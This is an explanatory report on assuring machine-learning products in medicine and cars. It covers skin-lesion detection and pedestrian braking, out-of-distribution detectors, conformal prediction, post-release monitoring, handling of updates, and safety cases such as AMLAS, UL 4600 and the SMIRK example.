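A system that is equally accurate on light and dark skin can still widen the gap in doctors' accuracy, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose primary-care doctors are right 20% of the time on light skin and 16% on dark skin, and the system is right 80% of the time on both. If doctors adopt its answer in 50% of light-skin cases but only 40% of dark-skin cases, their accuracy rises to 50% on light skin and about 42% on dark skin. Both groups of patients benefit, but the gap roughly doubles, from four points to about eight. Testing only the system would not reveal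 this gap.

Most of the photographs in the experiment showed rashes, and the doctors had no patient to question or examine, so the result is not enough to predict how much a melanoma product would widen or narrow the accuracy gap between skin tones in a clinic. It is still a strong reason to report the accuracy of assisted doctors separately for each skin tone, particularly for products aimed at primary care.

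### Access where dermatologists are scarce

The best argument for using these products before the evidence is complete is that many patients can't see a dermatologist soon. NICE reports that dermatology services in the UK receive 1.2 million referrals a year, about 60% of them urgent ones for suspected skin cancer. Only 6% of the urgent cases turn out to be skin cancer. The English NHS had 659 consultant dermatologists and 159 full-time vacancies, according to a 2021 review. People with painful conditions such as psoriasis wait longer because urgent cases fill the appointments.

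Delay can also harm people with cancer. A respondent quoted in NICE's *Consultation comments and responses* claimed that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are on non-urgent pathways, and that the resulting delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian patients. If so, withholding a product until it has been proven on dark skin could prolong delays for some of the people the precaution is meant to protect.

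The two products affect the shortage of dermatologists in opposite ways. Doctors use DermaSensor before deciding whether to refer a patient. The first reader study's figures imply that, for 1,000 suspicious lesions with the same share of high-risk ones as the main study, doctors using the device would refer about 13 more high-risk lesions and about 100 more low-risk ones, raising total referrals from about 595 to 710. Some of the extra appointments may be worthwhile, since study dermatologists treated or actively managed 59.5% of the false positives in later research reported by Dermatology Times (2025). But the extra referrals would lengthen waits in regions with too few dermatologists, and some patients would have an unnecessary biopsy and a scar.

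DERM is used after referral and can shorten the queue, but its mistakes are more dangerous because people with cancer can be sent home. Suppose it assesses 10,000 urgent referrals, including 600 cancers, with a sensitivity of 97%. It would miss 18 cancers, and those patients might ignore later changes because they had been told the lesion was harmless. Dermatologists miss cancers too, so the fair comparison is with the cancers they would have missed in the same patients, plus any harm caused by the wait to see them.

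It is also unclear whether DERM frees dermatologists' time. NICE's programme director, quoted in Building Better Healthcare's *AI skin cancer detection system gets recommended for conditional NHS use*, said it could halve the number of referrals to dermatologists on the urgent pathway. In its guidance, however, NICE calls the effect on capacity unclear. Many patients would prefer a face-to-face appointment, and members of the public on NICE's committee worried that people would not trust an automated all-clear and would go back to their family doctor. NICE has asked for counts of how many patients DERM moves off the urgent pathway and how many still need to see a dermatologist in person. If the number who need to be seen in person doesn't fall, patients will have taken on the risk of automated discharge without getting shorter waits.

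## Handling unfamiliar inputs and monitoring after release

DERM can discharge a patient from the urgent pathway without a clinician checking the result, so it matters how such a product handles a picture unlike any in its tests. The picture might show a tattooed mole or a disease absent from the training data. Every product eventually receives such inputs. A manufacturer can add a detector that recognises unfamiliar inputs, and monitor the released product for failures the detector doesn't prevent.

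### What a product can do with an unfamiliar input

| Response | Skin-lesion product | Pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for another image | Safe while the patient is still there, but a sharper picture of an unknown disease is still unfamiliar | The next frame comes in a thirtieth of a second, but probably shows the same thing |
| Hand over to a person | Safe if a clinician sees the patient soon | Too slow once a collision is near |
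| Use another source | A physical examination or biopsy | Radar or lidar, if it detects the person |
| Act cautiously | Refer the patient | Slow down early; sudden hard braking endangers the car behind |
| Do nothing | Dangerous if the patient takes it as an all-clear | The same as missing the pedestrian |

A consumer app has no clinician to hand the case to, so an "unable to assess" result has to come with advice to see a doctor, or some users will assume nothing is wrong.

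A pedestrian detector can't safely abstain at speed, because the car keeps moving. At 60 km/h, a car travels 25 metres while its driver takes a second and a half to react to a warning, and emergency braking could have stopped it in roughly that distance. Slowing down works better than warning the driver when the unfamiliar condition lasts, as with fog or a dirty lens. If a car slows from 50 to 30 km/h in fog before anyone steps into the road, its emergency stopping distance falls from about 19 metres to 8.5.

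Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, adjust this caution to the network's uncertainty. They use familiar data to find the largest ratio of perception error to uncertainty. In use, the vehicle multiplies that ratio by the network's current uncertainty to get a safety margin. If the ratio is half a metre per unit of uncertainty, the vehicle assumes an error of up to 1.5 metres at an uncertainty of 3. They tested the method in simulation, on a small race car and a four-legged robot. It fails if the network makes a large error while its uncertainty is low, because the margin then stays small. They also point out that switching to a fallback controller can come too late.

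### Three kinds of detector

Most detectors score how unusual each input is and flag inputs that score above a threshold. The developer might set the threshold so that the detector flags 5% of familiar images.

The simplest score is the network's own confidence, measured by its highest class score. The detector flags an image when that score is low. A lesion that scores 0.35 for "mole", 0.33 for "melanoma" and 0.32 for "wart" gets a flag, and one that scores 0.97 for "mole" doesn't. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) established this method, and a later comparison cited by Hodge and colleagues found it the best overall of five, though none was best on every dataset. Its weakness is that a classifier has to divide its score among the classes it knows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu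 and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained only on cars and trucks, which may label a dog a truck with high confidence.

Distance-based detectors use the network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before it chooses a class. The developer runs the training images through the network and records the average features, μ, for each class, and how the features vary around those averages, Σ. For a new image with features z, the detector calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

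d² = min over classes of (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The Σ⁻¹ term gives less weight to directions in which familiar images vary a lot. A shift of 2 units adds 1 to d² if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5. The method fails when the network never learned the features that would distinguish the new input. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its distance scores separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training did not require the network to learn how dogs differ from cats.

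The last kind of detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it from them. The developer trains it on familiar images, so it should reconstruct those well and others badly. The detector averages the squared differences between the pixels of the original and the copy, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. Hodge and her co-authors warn that this method is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the training domain, which are often the ones that matter.

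*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an autoencoder of this kind in a pedestrian braking system. The system follows the rule "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", so if the detector rejects an object in one frame, the system keeps rejecting it whatever the later frames show. This keeps the decision consistent in SMIRK's simple scenarios, which contain one object each. But if the car doesn't brake for rejected objects, a single odd frame could leave a real person unprotected.

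Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, note that a slower out-of-distribution detector can be more accurate but takes computing resources from the network that looks for obstacles. They report that designing the two together cut the estimated risk by 42.3% with the same hardware use.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

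Suppose a product receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are out-of-domain. Its detector catches 90% of the out-of-domain inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the in-domain ones.

| | Out-of-domain | Familiar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are correct, and ten unfamiliar inputs go unflagged. A clinic could accept this if it has time to review 585 extra patients, but a car could not act on every flag, because a 5% false-alarm rate at 30 frames a second means three false alarms every two seconds.

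The detector also misses most of the network's errors on familiar inputs. Suppose the network is wrong on 30% of the 100 out-of-domain inputs and 3% of the 9,900 familiar ones, which makes 30 and 297 errors. If the detector's flags are unrelated to these errors within each group, it catches 27 of the 30 but only about 15 of the 297. In total, it catches about 13% of the errors, even though it flags 90% of the out-of-domain inputs.

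The network may mislabel a familiar input, such as an early melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole. An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling makes networks trained this way uncertain, although ceiling colour has nothing to do with collisions.

Researchers treat the two problems as separate tasks, which *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls misclassification detection and out-of-distribution detection. A manufacturer should measure performance on both and check how many dangerous errors remain after the product has acted on every flag.

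### Why a detector needs its own out-of-domain tests

A detector for unfamiliar inputs is also fitted to particular data, so it can fail on inputs its developer didn't foresee. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) cites evidence that detectors built with examples of one kind of unfamiliar input do poorly on other kinds.

Whether a detection method flags an unfamiliar object can depend on the object's colour. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on ISIC images without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested whether 40 detection methods flagged new images containing them. Most methods did better when the ink or chart was similar in colour to a lesion. The Mahalanobis method's AUC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, although black is less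 similar to the colours in a lesion. The difference remained when the researchers recoloured the charts in the same images.

They attribute this to the distance formula, which gives less weight to changes in colour, even extreme ones, because colour varies a lot among lesions. Feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 percentage points of AUC on the dissimilar colours, compared with 1.5 for confidence-based methods. The images that were harder to detect also reduced the classifier's accuracy, by about 20 points for purple ink and about 9 for black ink. Varying the colours during training didn't reliably help. Removing the colour-sensitive features narrowed the gap for several methods, but the developer needs examples of the unfamiliar colours to find those features.

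Training a network to cope with new clinics can also damage its detector for unfamiliar images. Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, examined 13 skin-lesion networks trained to represent images from ISIC similarly to those from PAD-UFES, a Brazilian collection of phone photographs. This training makes the diagnosis depend less on where an image came from. But in all 13 networks, the typical PAD-UFES image was closer to the ISIC training data than new ISIC images were. The detector, which flags images far from the training data, had an AUC of about 0.40, which is worse than chance.

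A classifier trained on labelled examples from both collections could still tell them apart, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81, so the features contained the information but the distance calculation didn't use it. The training was designed to hide this difference, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks. Developers who use such training do have reason to test the detector again afterwards.

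Even methods designed for medicine have modest success at detecting unfamiliar skin images. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the full method had an AUC of 0.86 on one skin collection and 0.73 on another.

The detector can be stress-tested in the same way as the network. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) trained a simulated braking system with rain settings from 0 to 20, then ran 200 episodes, 92 of them with rain above 20. A manufacturer would repeat this for snow, glare, new clothing and a scratched lens, and withhold some kinds of unfamiliar input from the developers until the final test. Hodge and her co-authors recommend stating the requirement as a detection rate and a false-alarm rate instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

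### Conformal prediction and what shift does to it

Conformal prediction turns a network's scores into a set of possible answers with a guarantee attached. A developer who wants the set to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time can proceed as follows:

1. Set aside 999 lesions with known diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each one, record 1 minus the score the network gave to the correct diagnosis.
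3. Sort these numbers and take the 900th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new lesion, list every diagnosis with a score of at least 0.15.

If a new lesion scores 0.70 for "mole", 0.20 for "melanoma" and 0.10 for "wart", the set is "mole or melanoma", and the product should refer the patient. The guarantee holds for any network, though a bad one will produce large sets. The guarantee requires the new case and the 999 earlier ones to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as if they had all been drawn from the same pool.

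The guarantee is an average over all patients. If 2% of lesions are melanomas, the sets could omit the correct diagnosis for every melanoma and still contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. A developer can calibrate on melanomas separately, but needs at least nine of them for a 90% guarantee and 99 for a 99% guarantee. With fewer, every patient's set has to include "melanoma".

Distribution shift breaks the assumption that new cases come from the same pool as the calibration cases. Suppose a new phone camera lowers the melanoma score of most melanomas from 0.20 to 0.10. The product then leaves "melanoma" out of their prediction sets, and nothing in its output shows that the guarantee no longer holds. Statisticians can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, but only if they know how the mix of images has changed and the correct label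 for any given image is still the same.

In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a related guarantee for lidar holds under new conditions. Four networks detected cars in laser scans, and the system rejected a detection if their position estimates differed too much or their confidence scores were too low. Patel and Jung chose each rejection threshold so that, with 95% confidence, wrong detections would make up no more than a set share of the accepted ones in the average frame. They then applied each threshold unchanged at another distance, in rain or on another dataset.

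With a limit of 1%, one threshold from the nuScenes dataset exceeded the limit on the KITTI dataset in all five random data splits. Rain caused failures only at looser limits. At a limit of 10%, wrong detections made up 9% of the accepted ones in clear weather and 17% in rain. The uncertainty score's AUC for telling right detections from wrong ones rose from 0.84 to 0.86, so a developer who checked only the AUC would have seen no problem. More of the detections were wrong in rain to begin with, and they were spread differently over the frames.

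Where a transferred threshold did keep to the 1% limit, it accepted at most 29% of the correct car detections. If a pedestrian detector behaved this way, the vehicle would rarely brake for people, although it would also rarely brake unnecessarily.

These results assume that frames are independent, but frames from the same recording are not. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, they could no longer statistically establish any of the failures, and they could not show that any threshold met the 1% limit either. For each condition, the zero-failure calculation gives a minimum of 299 independent recordings to choose a threshold for a 1% limit and 368 to test it. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, only 24 of them in daytime rain. The study covers only cars and one network design, so its results are a reason for caution about thresholds in new conditions, but they don't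 show how often pedestrian detectors fail.

### What to record after release

The UN regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to monitor their vehicles, but a monitoring plan needs good records to be useful. A skin-lesion product should log the image, the camera, the software version, the network's scores, any detector flag and what the clinician did. A car can't store everything, so it might save the seconds around each activation, each hard stop by the driver and each disagreement between sensors. In both cases, the log must include a small random sample of ordinary use, because otherwise it contains only events already marked as unusual.

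Silent misses are errors that leave no trace when they happen, but later frames can expose some of them. If a car detects a pedestrian at 15 metres, engineers can follow that person back through the video and check whether the network should have reported them at 40 metres. Radar and lidar recordings can reveal other misses. Somebody has to look through randomly chosen footage to find the people whom every sensor missed.

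Random checks find few missed melanomas. In the earlier clinic example, with 95% sensitivity and 2% prevalence, ten of the 4,910 lesions the product leaves unflagged are melanomas. A random sample of 500 for a dermatologist to review would contain about one. Reviewing the lesions that scored just below the threshold would probably find more, but would give a biased estimate of the total number missed. The service therefore also has to link its records to a cancer registry.

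A screening service often learns of the melanomas it missed only months later. Suppose it normally misses five a month, and a faulty update raises this to 15. Suppose also that a missed melanoma takes nine months on average to be discovered, with the same chance of discovery each month. After three months, only about four of the 15 will be known. If the service calculates its sensitivity from those four and the cancers it found immediately, the result will look excellent. It should instead compare each month's patients with earlier groups at the same time since screening. Four known misses after three months is worrying if a normal month's patients would have produced one or two by then.

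Faster signals can prompt an investigation in the meantime. Hodge and colleagues describe control charts, which plot a measure such as the average distance from the training data and raise an alert when it leaves its normal range. A change of camera can show up on the chart within days. The chart doesn't show whether the diagnoses have become worse, so somebody still has to label a sample of recent images.

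Reports by subgroup should include the inputs that the product refused to judge. If nine-tenths of patients have lighter skin, an overall refusal rate of 5% could combine a 4% rate for them with a 14% rate for the rest. Refusals remove difficult cases from the accuracy figures, so the product could look fair while refusing to judge dark-skinned patients far more often.

The manufacturer should decide before release which results will lead it to investigate, restrict or withdraw the product. A higher limit causes fewer false alarms but delays the response to a real increase in errors. Suppose a service expects three known missed cancers a quarter and will suspend the product if it sees eight. Chance alone would cause a suspension in about 1% of quarters. But if the true rate doubled to six, the count would reach eight in only about 26% of quarters, so the service would take about a year, on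 average, to react. Adding up how far the counts exceed three over several quarters would catch a lasting increase sooner, and a lower limit could trigger an investigation without a suspension. Some single events should be enough to trigger action, such as a car failing to detect a pedestrian in plain daylight.

### When an update voids earlier evidence

| Change | Results that no longer hold | What to rerun |
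|---|---|---|
| New threshold, same network | Sensitivity, specificity and false-alarm rates | Recalculate them from stored scores, for each subgroup |
| Retrained network | All results for the network and its detector | Every test, including stress tests and subgroup tests |
| New camera | Results that depend on the images | Tests with the new camera, including the detector's false alarms |
| New tracking or braking logic | Results for whole encounters | Track tests and simulations; the network's frame scores still hold |
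| New country or type of user | The claim that the test resembles use | The data audit, then tests on local cases |

Retraining requires the most work because two networks with the same overall score can behave differently in new conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues found. Hodge and colleagues add that after a lasting shift in the inputs, the manufacturer may have to retrain the detector too, and revise the operational design domain and the safety case.

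Testing an updated network takes less work if engineers run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Suppose the new version corrects 40 misses and introduces 12 others. The overall score improves, but engineers should look at all 12 new misses, since they may all be pedestrians in the rain. The manufacturer can then run the new version in shadow mode before the car acts on its detections. If the developers used the stored cases to improve the network, they still need to test it on new ones.

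The US lets the maker of a medical device agree on these tests with the FDA in advance. Congress authorised predetermined change control plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. In a plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker doesn't need a new application for changes that follow it.

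For example, a plan might let the maker retrain yearly to support new phone models and release each new version only if it passes a test on 200 newly collected melanomas and does no worse in any skin-tone group. Offering the product to consumers would change its intended use, so it would need a separate application. The plan fixes the pass mark in advance, but an assessor should also check how many versions the maker may try on the same 200 melanomas, since one could pass by luck.

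Vehicle rules focus on the update process. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires manufacturers to track software versions and assess whether an update affects anything the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to them. If an update fails to install, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous software or to a safe state. In the US, manufacturers need no approval for an update, but they must file a recall when they correct a safety defect. An update may not fix the fault, as some of Waymo's school-bus violations suggest, so its tests should include one that reproduces the fault.

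### Whether monitoring can replace testing before release

Some developers would rather release early and correct problems as they appear, since real use reveals faults that no test anticipated. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm occurs before the manufacturer can stop it:

harm before withdrawal ≈ cases needed to notice the fault + new cases per day × days of delay

The cars in the invented fleet described earlier meet a million situations a year in which only the braking function can prevent a collision. If a faulty update makes them fail in one of every 1,000 such situations, it causes 2.7 collisions a day. If the manufacturer needs five collisions to recognise a pattern, crash reports take 60 days to arrive, and a correction takes another week, about 189 people will have been hit before the fault is fixed. Testing the update in 3,000 such situations before release would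 have had about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure.

For skin lesions, the harm is less visible and the delay is longer. If a consumer product assesses a million lesions a year, including 2,000 melanomas, a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 85% means it misses 200 more melanomas a year. If registry data take nine months to reveal the fall, it will have missed 150 more by then. A test on 300 stored melanomas could have revealed the fall in an afternoon, because the product would have missed about 45 of them instead of 15.

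Monitoring is better than testing at finding very rare faults. If an update fails in one situation in a million, 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss the fault, but it will cause about one collision a year across the fleet. A manufacturer can also release an update gradually. If only 1% of the cars in the example above receive the update, the fault in that example causes about two collisions during the 67 days of delay, and the total falls from 189 to about seven. But the first five collisions then take six months to accumulate, so a manufacturer that expands the release after a month without collisions has learned almost nothing about the fault and will expose the rest of the fleet to it.

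## Assembling the evidence and deciding

Before a release, a manufacturer may have a data audit, several sets of test results, a record from earlier use and a monitoring plan. Some of this evidence will be strong, some weak, and some about a slightly different product. A safety case organizes it so that someone else can check whether it justifies the release.

### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim about the product, such as "in its intended use, this braking system misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000". An argument then divides the claim into narrower ones, perhaps for daylight, for lamplit streets at night and for rain, until evidence can support each one directly. For lamplit streets, the evidence might be 3,500 encounters without a miss. The case also lists its assumptions, for example that the people who reviewed the footage noticed every miss. Many engineers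 draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, which has different symbols for claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions.

Setting the case out like this shows an assessor where it could fail. The evidence may be wrong because the reviewers overlooked some misses. The evidence may be correct but support only a weaker claim than the one made, because all 3,500 encounters took place on the same four streets. Or every narrow claim may be true while the main claim is false, because nobody wrote a narrow claim for dusk. To prevent this last fault, Shahbeigi and colleagues want the conditions attached to the requirements to together cover the whole intended use.

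Hodge and colleagues add that somebody has to approve the case before deployment and the manufacturer has to maintain it as long as the product is in use. If the car later overlooks one pedestrian in 200 in rain, the claim about rain is false, and so is every claim that depends on it.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, and at the end of each, the engineers write an argument by filling in a template. The six arguments and their evidence make up the safety case.

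| Stage | Work | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the product's safety requirements the network must meet | Safety requirements for the component; scoping argument |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable requirements | Machine-learning safety requirements; validation results; requirements argument |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements and a report justifying them; data generation log; development, internal test and verification datasets; data validation results; data argument |
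| 4. Learning | Train candidate networks and choose one | Model development log; the network; internal test results; learning argument |
| 5. Verification | Have independent people test the network | Verification log; verification results; verification argument |
| 6. Deployment | Put the network into the product and test the whole | Log of erroneous behaviour; integration test results; deployment argument |

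In the scoping stage, the requirements for the network depend on the people and other components around it. For a cancer-screening product, engineers have to consider how closely a clinician will check its output. If a car also has a radar that can detect pedestrians, the requirements for the camera network may be less strict.

The second stage must produce requirements for performance (how often the network is right) and robustness (whether it stays right as light, pose or equipment varies). Experts then review these requirements, or engineers simulate a product that barely meets them, to check that such a product would be safe.

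The engineers set requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. A written requirement for balance would have exposed the problem before training. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that the data will have gaps. The validation results should list these gaps and explain why each is acceptable, as in the coverage audits described earlier.

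During the learning stage, the developers keep a log of why they chose a particular design, threshold or candidate network. If the network later fails in bright sunlight, the log may help them find the decision that caused the failure.

People other than the developers should verify the network, using data the developers have never seen. They should collect difficult but realistic cases and try to make the network fail. Mathematical proofs can supplement these tests, but they often address a narrower question. For example, an assessor can learn little about how the network performs in rain from a proof that its output stays the same when each pixel of one image changes by less than 0.06.

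In the last stage, engineers test the complete product. They also record the errors they expect from the network and how the product will handle them. A failure at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. It takes as given the product's safety requirements, including the tolerable risk, and its first template states this assumption. A team could follow all six stages perfectly and still justify a dangerous product if those requirements were wrong.

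### What UL 4600 adds

UL 4600 covers the rest of the product. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards organisation, published it in 2020, and Philip Koopman, whose criticism of average-driver benchmarks appeared earlier, led the drafting. The standard is voluntary and applies to products that operate without human supervision, such as driverless cars. Neither an emergency brake nor a skin-lesion product fits that scope exactly, but assessors of both can borrow its methods.

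It requires a safety case for the complete product over its whole life, including maintenance, software updates and the behaviour of people nearby. Long lists of topics and known pitfalls prompt the safety case's writers to deal with hazards they might otherwise forget. They can reject a prompt that doesn't apply, but for many prompts they must explain why.

UL 4600 also connects the safety case to monitoring through safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim is still true. For the claim about one pedestrian in 1,000, the indicator might be the number of pedestrians the system missed in a monthly random sample of footage. The standard requires an independent assessment, but it sets no maximum crash rate and requires no track tests, so two conforming products can have very different levels of risk.

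### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

Manufacturers rarely publish their safety cases, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents one for the perception component of SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that Swedish researchers and engineers built for a simulator. They applied AMLAS to the component and published the software, the data and all 34 items that AMLAS calls for (11 inputs and templates, and 23 outputs).

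SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An autoencoder then checks whether the object resembles the training data, and SMIRK brakes only if it does.

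The team added this check because of how it ranked the hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, that person is likely to die, but the driver still has a chance to brake. The driver can't prevent the car from braking hard for no reason. So when the check rejects an object, SMIRK leaves the decision to the driver.

All the images came from the simulator. The team filmed eight human figures in 616 scenarios each, varying the person's speed, direction and distance, and also filmed five plain shapes, such as cones and cubes, that the car should not brake for. The team trained the detector on two men and a woman. A separate company then tested the detector on 208,884 images showing three other figures (a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker) and two unfamiliar shapes.

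| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per 100 images, within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK's detector alone raised too many false alarms to meet the requirement, and about half of them were for pyramids. With the check added, SMIRK rejected every plain shape and met the requirement, but its misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

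The team concluded that the component met every requirement. For the last row, however, the team reported the results against a limit of 3%, while the written requirement is that 99% of sequences must have no more than one miss. One of the two figures may be a mistake. If the written requirement is correct, the component with its check fails it.

A more serious problem is that the construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 misses that the check added, all within 50 metres. Each figure appears in about a third of the images, so SMIRK missed him in nearly 9% of his images at that distance, above the 7% limit. The rate for the child was 0.8%. The average of 3.2% doesn't show this difference, and the team named children as the most troublesome group. The training figures wore casual or business clothes, so the check may have treated work clothes as unfamiliar. Road workers are also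 among the people most exposed to the fault with reflective clothing that IIHS found in real cars.

The team also ran the whole system through 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 combinations so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK started to brake in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the car slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. In the other, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before hitting them. Full braking during the second or so before impact could have reduced its speed by several metres per second, so an assessor would want to know why it hardly slowed. Both runs counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking.

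SMIRK's results show that the detector can recognise simulated people it has never seen, including a child when it had trained only on adults. They also show that a team that didn't invent AMLAS can follow it from start to finish. They don't show that the detector would work on a road. The simulated scene has no shadows, signposts or animals unless somebody adds them, so the false-alarm results cover little beyond a few plain shapes. Every pedestrian also has the same radar signature. The team warns that similar tests can give considerably different results in another simulator, and that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

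AMLAS requires evidence that the test setting represents the setting in which the component will run. SMIRK meets this requirement easily because it runs only in the simulator where it was tested. A commercial product would find it hard to meet. A manufacturer that put the detector in a car would need new evidence that the tests represent conditions on the road, and until it had that evidence, most of the results above would give little support for deployment.

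### A braking system sold in a new country

Once the claims are separate, the assessor can decide on each one. Deployment is justified if the evidence covers the claim and meets the limit. Restrictions work if the product or its users can reliably recognise and avoid the condition that lacks evidence. A trial makes sense if the evidence is missing but the manufacturer can protect people while collecting it. The assessor should refuse if the evidence shows that the product fails, or if its errors would harm people before anyone noticed them.

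The examples below are hypothetical, and their figures are invented. In the first, a manufacturer wants to sell its pedestrian braking system in a hotter country with busier roadsides. Its limits are one missed pedestrian per 1,000 encounters, for every group, and one false activation per 100,000 km. It has run the system there in shadow mode, and reviewers have watched all the footage.

| Claim | Evidence held | Gap | Decision |
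|---|---|---|---|
| It detects adults by day | 8,000 local encounters, one missed | None; the upper limit is one in 1,690 | Deploy |
| It detects adults at night | 3,500 local encounters on lamplit streets, none missed | No data from unlit roads | Deploy with restrictions: lamplit streets only |
| It detects children | 3,000 staged tests at home, none missed; 90 local encounters, none missed | The local data rule out only miss rates above 3.3%; the training data contain no local school uniforms | Trial only |
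| It seldom brakes for nothing | Two false activations in 400,000 km at home; three in 60,000 km locally, all for roadside stalls | The local rate is five times the limit | Refuse |

The manufacturer should not sell this version. A system exactly at the limit would produce three or more false activations in 60,000 km only about 2% of the time, though the three observed might still be bad luck. The car cannot avoid streets with stalls, so no restriction would help. The good results for adults don't make up for this, because every driver behind one of these cars would be exposed to the fault.

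Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network and the false activations stop. It then has to repeat the tests for adults because the network has changed. The evidence on children will still be limited. Some assessors would allow sales at this point, on the earlier argument that imperfect emergency braking can still save lives. But the manufacturer could stage tests with local children in a few months, which is a small delay compared with the years the cars will spend on the road.

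### A skin-lesion product moving from clinic to phone

In the second example, a company sells a product that family practices use with a dedicated camera. The product flagged 285 of 300 melanomas, and the target sensitivity is at least 90%. The company now wants to replace the camera with a phone, first for clinic staff and then for people at home.

| Claim | Evidence held | Gap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
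| Clinic staff can use a phone with a dermoscopic lens | 200 melanomas photographed with two phone models, 190 flagged | Only 12 of the melanomas were on dark skin, 11 of them flagged; no other phones tested | Deploy with restrictions: those two models, and a clinician reviews every result on dark skin |
| Patients' own photographs are good enough | 40 melanomas photographed at home, 33 flagged | Sensitivity is below the target and could be as low as 70% | Trial only |
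| People photograph the mole that matters | None; clinicians chose every lesion so far | The whole claim | Trial only |
| A person with an unflagged mole need not see a doctor | 2,000 unflagged clinic patients followed for a year, four melanomas found | A doctor had examined all 2,000 | Refuse |

The company can sell the clinic version with those restrictions. The network detected 11 of 12 cases on dark skin, which looks good but is compatible with a sensitivity of only 66%. The review protects these patients and produces the evidence needed to lift the restriction.

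For home use, the company needs the kind of prospective study described earlier for consumer products. It could not avoid the last claim by selling an app that only flags suspicious moles, because many users would take the absence of a flag as good news. The follow-up of clinic patients is not enough to support that claim, because those patients had already seen a doctor, who may have caught melanomas that the product missed.

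The company might object that its app would still help people who can't see a doctor for months. If so, it should compare the app with what those people do now, and run the trial in regions where the waits are longest.

### Signs of a weak case

An assessor with little time can start with the faults that most often make a case look better than it is.

An average reported without subgroup results is the easiest problem to spot. SMIRK's average met the limit, but its results for the construction worker did not. Outsiders can see this only because the team published results by type of person. If a manufacturer reports a single miss rate, the assessor should ask for the miss rate in the worst group and the number of people in that group.

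The claimed use may also be wider than the data, often because the wording has changed. For example, a test on adults standing upright is cited as evidence about "pedestrians", or a study of lesions that worried a doctor is cited as evidence about "skin lesions". Comparing the description of each test with the statement of intended use, word by word, takes an hour or two. The links that Abbaspour and colleagues draw from each safety requirement to the data make such changes harder to miss.

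A case with no failed tests should make an assessor more suspicious. If a team runs 50 demanding tests and each has a 5% chance of failing, all 50 will pass only about 8% of the time. A perfect record may mean that the product is excellent, that the tests were easy, or that somebody left out the failures. An assessor can check AMLAS's log of erroneous behaviour, and if it is empty, the team probably didn't search very hard.

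Evidence from an older version is harder to recognise because the product's name stays the same. Every result should be labelled with the network version, threshold and camera used, and the assessor should check that these match the product on sale.

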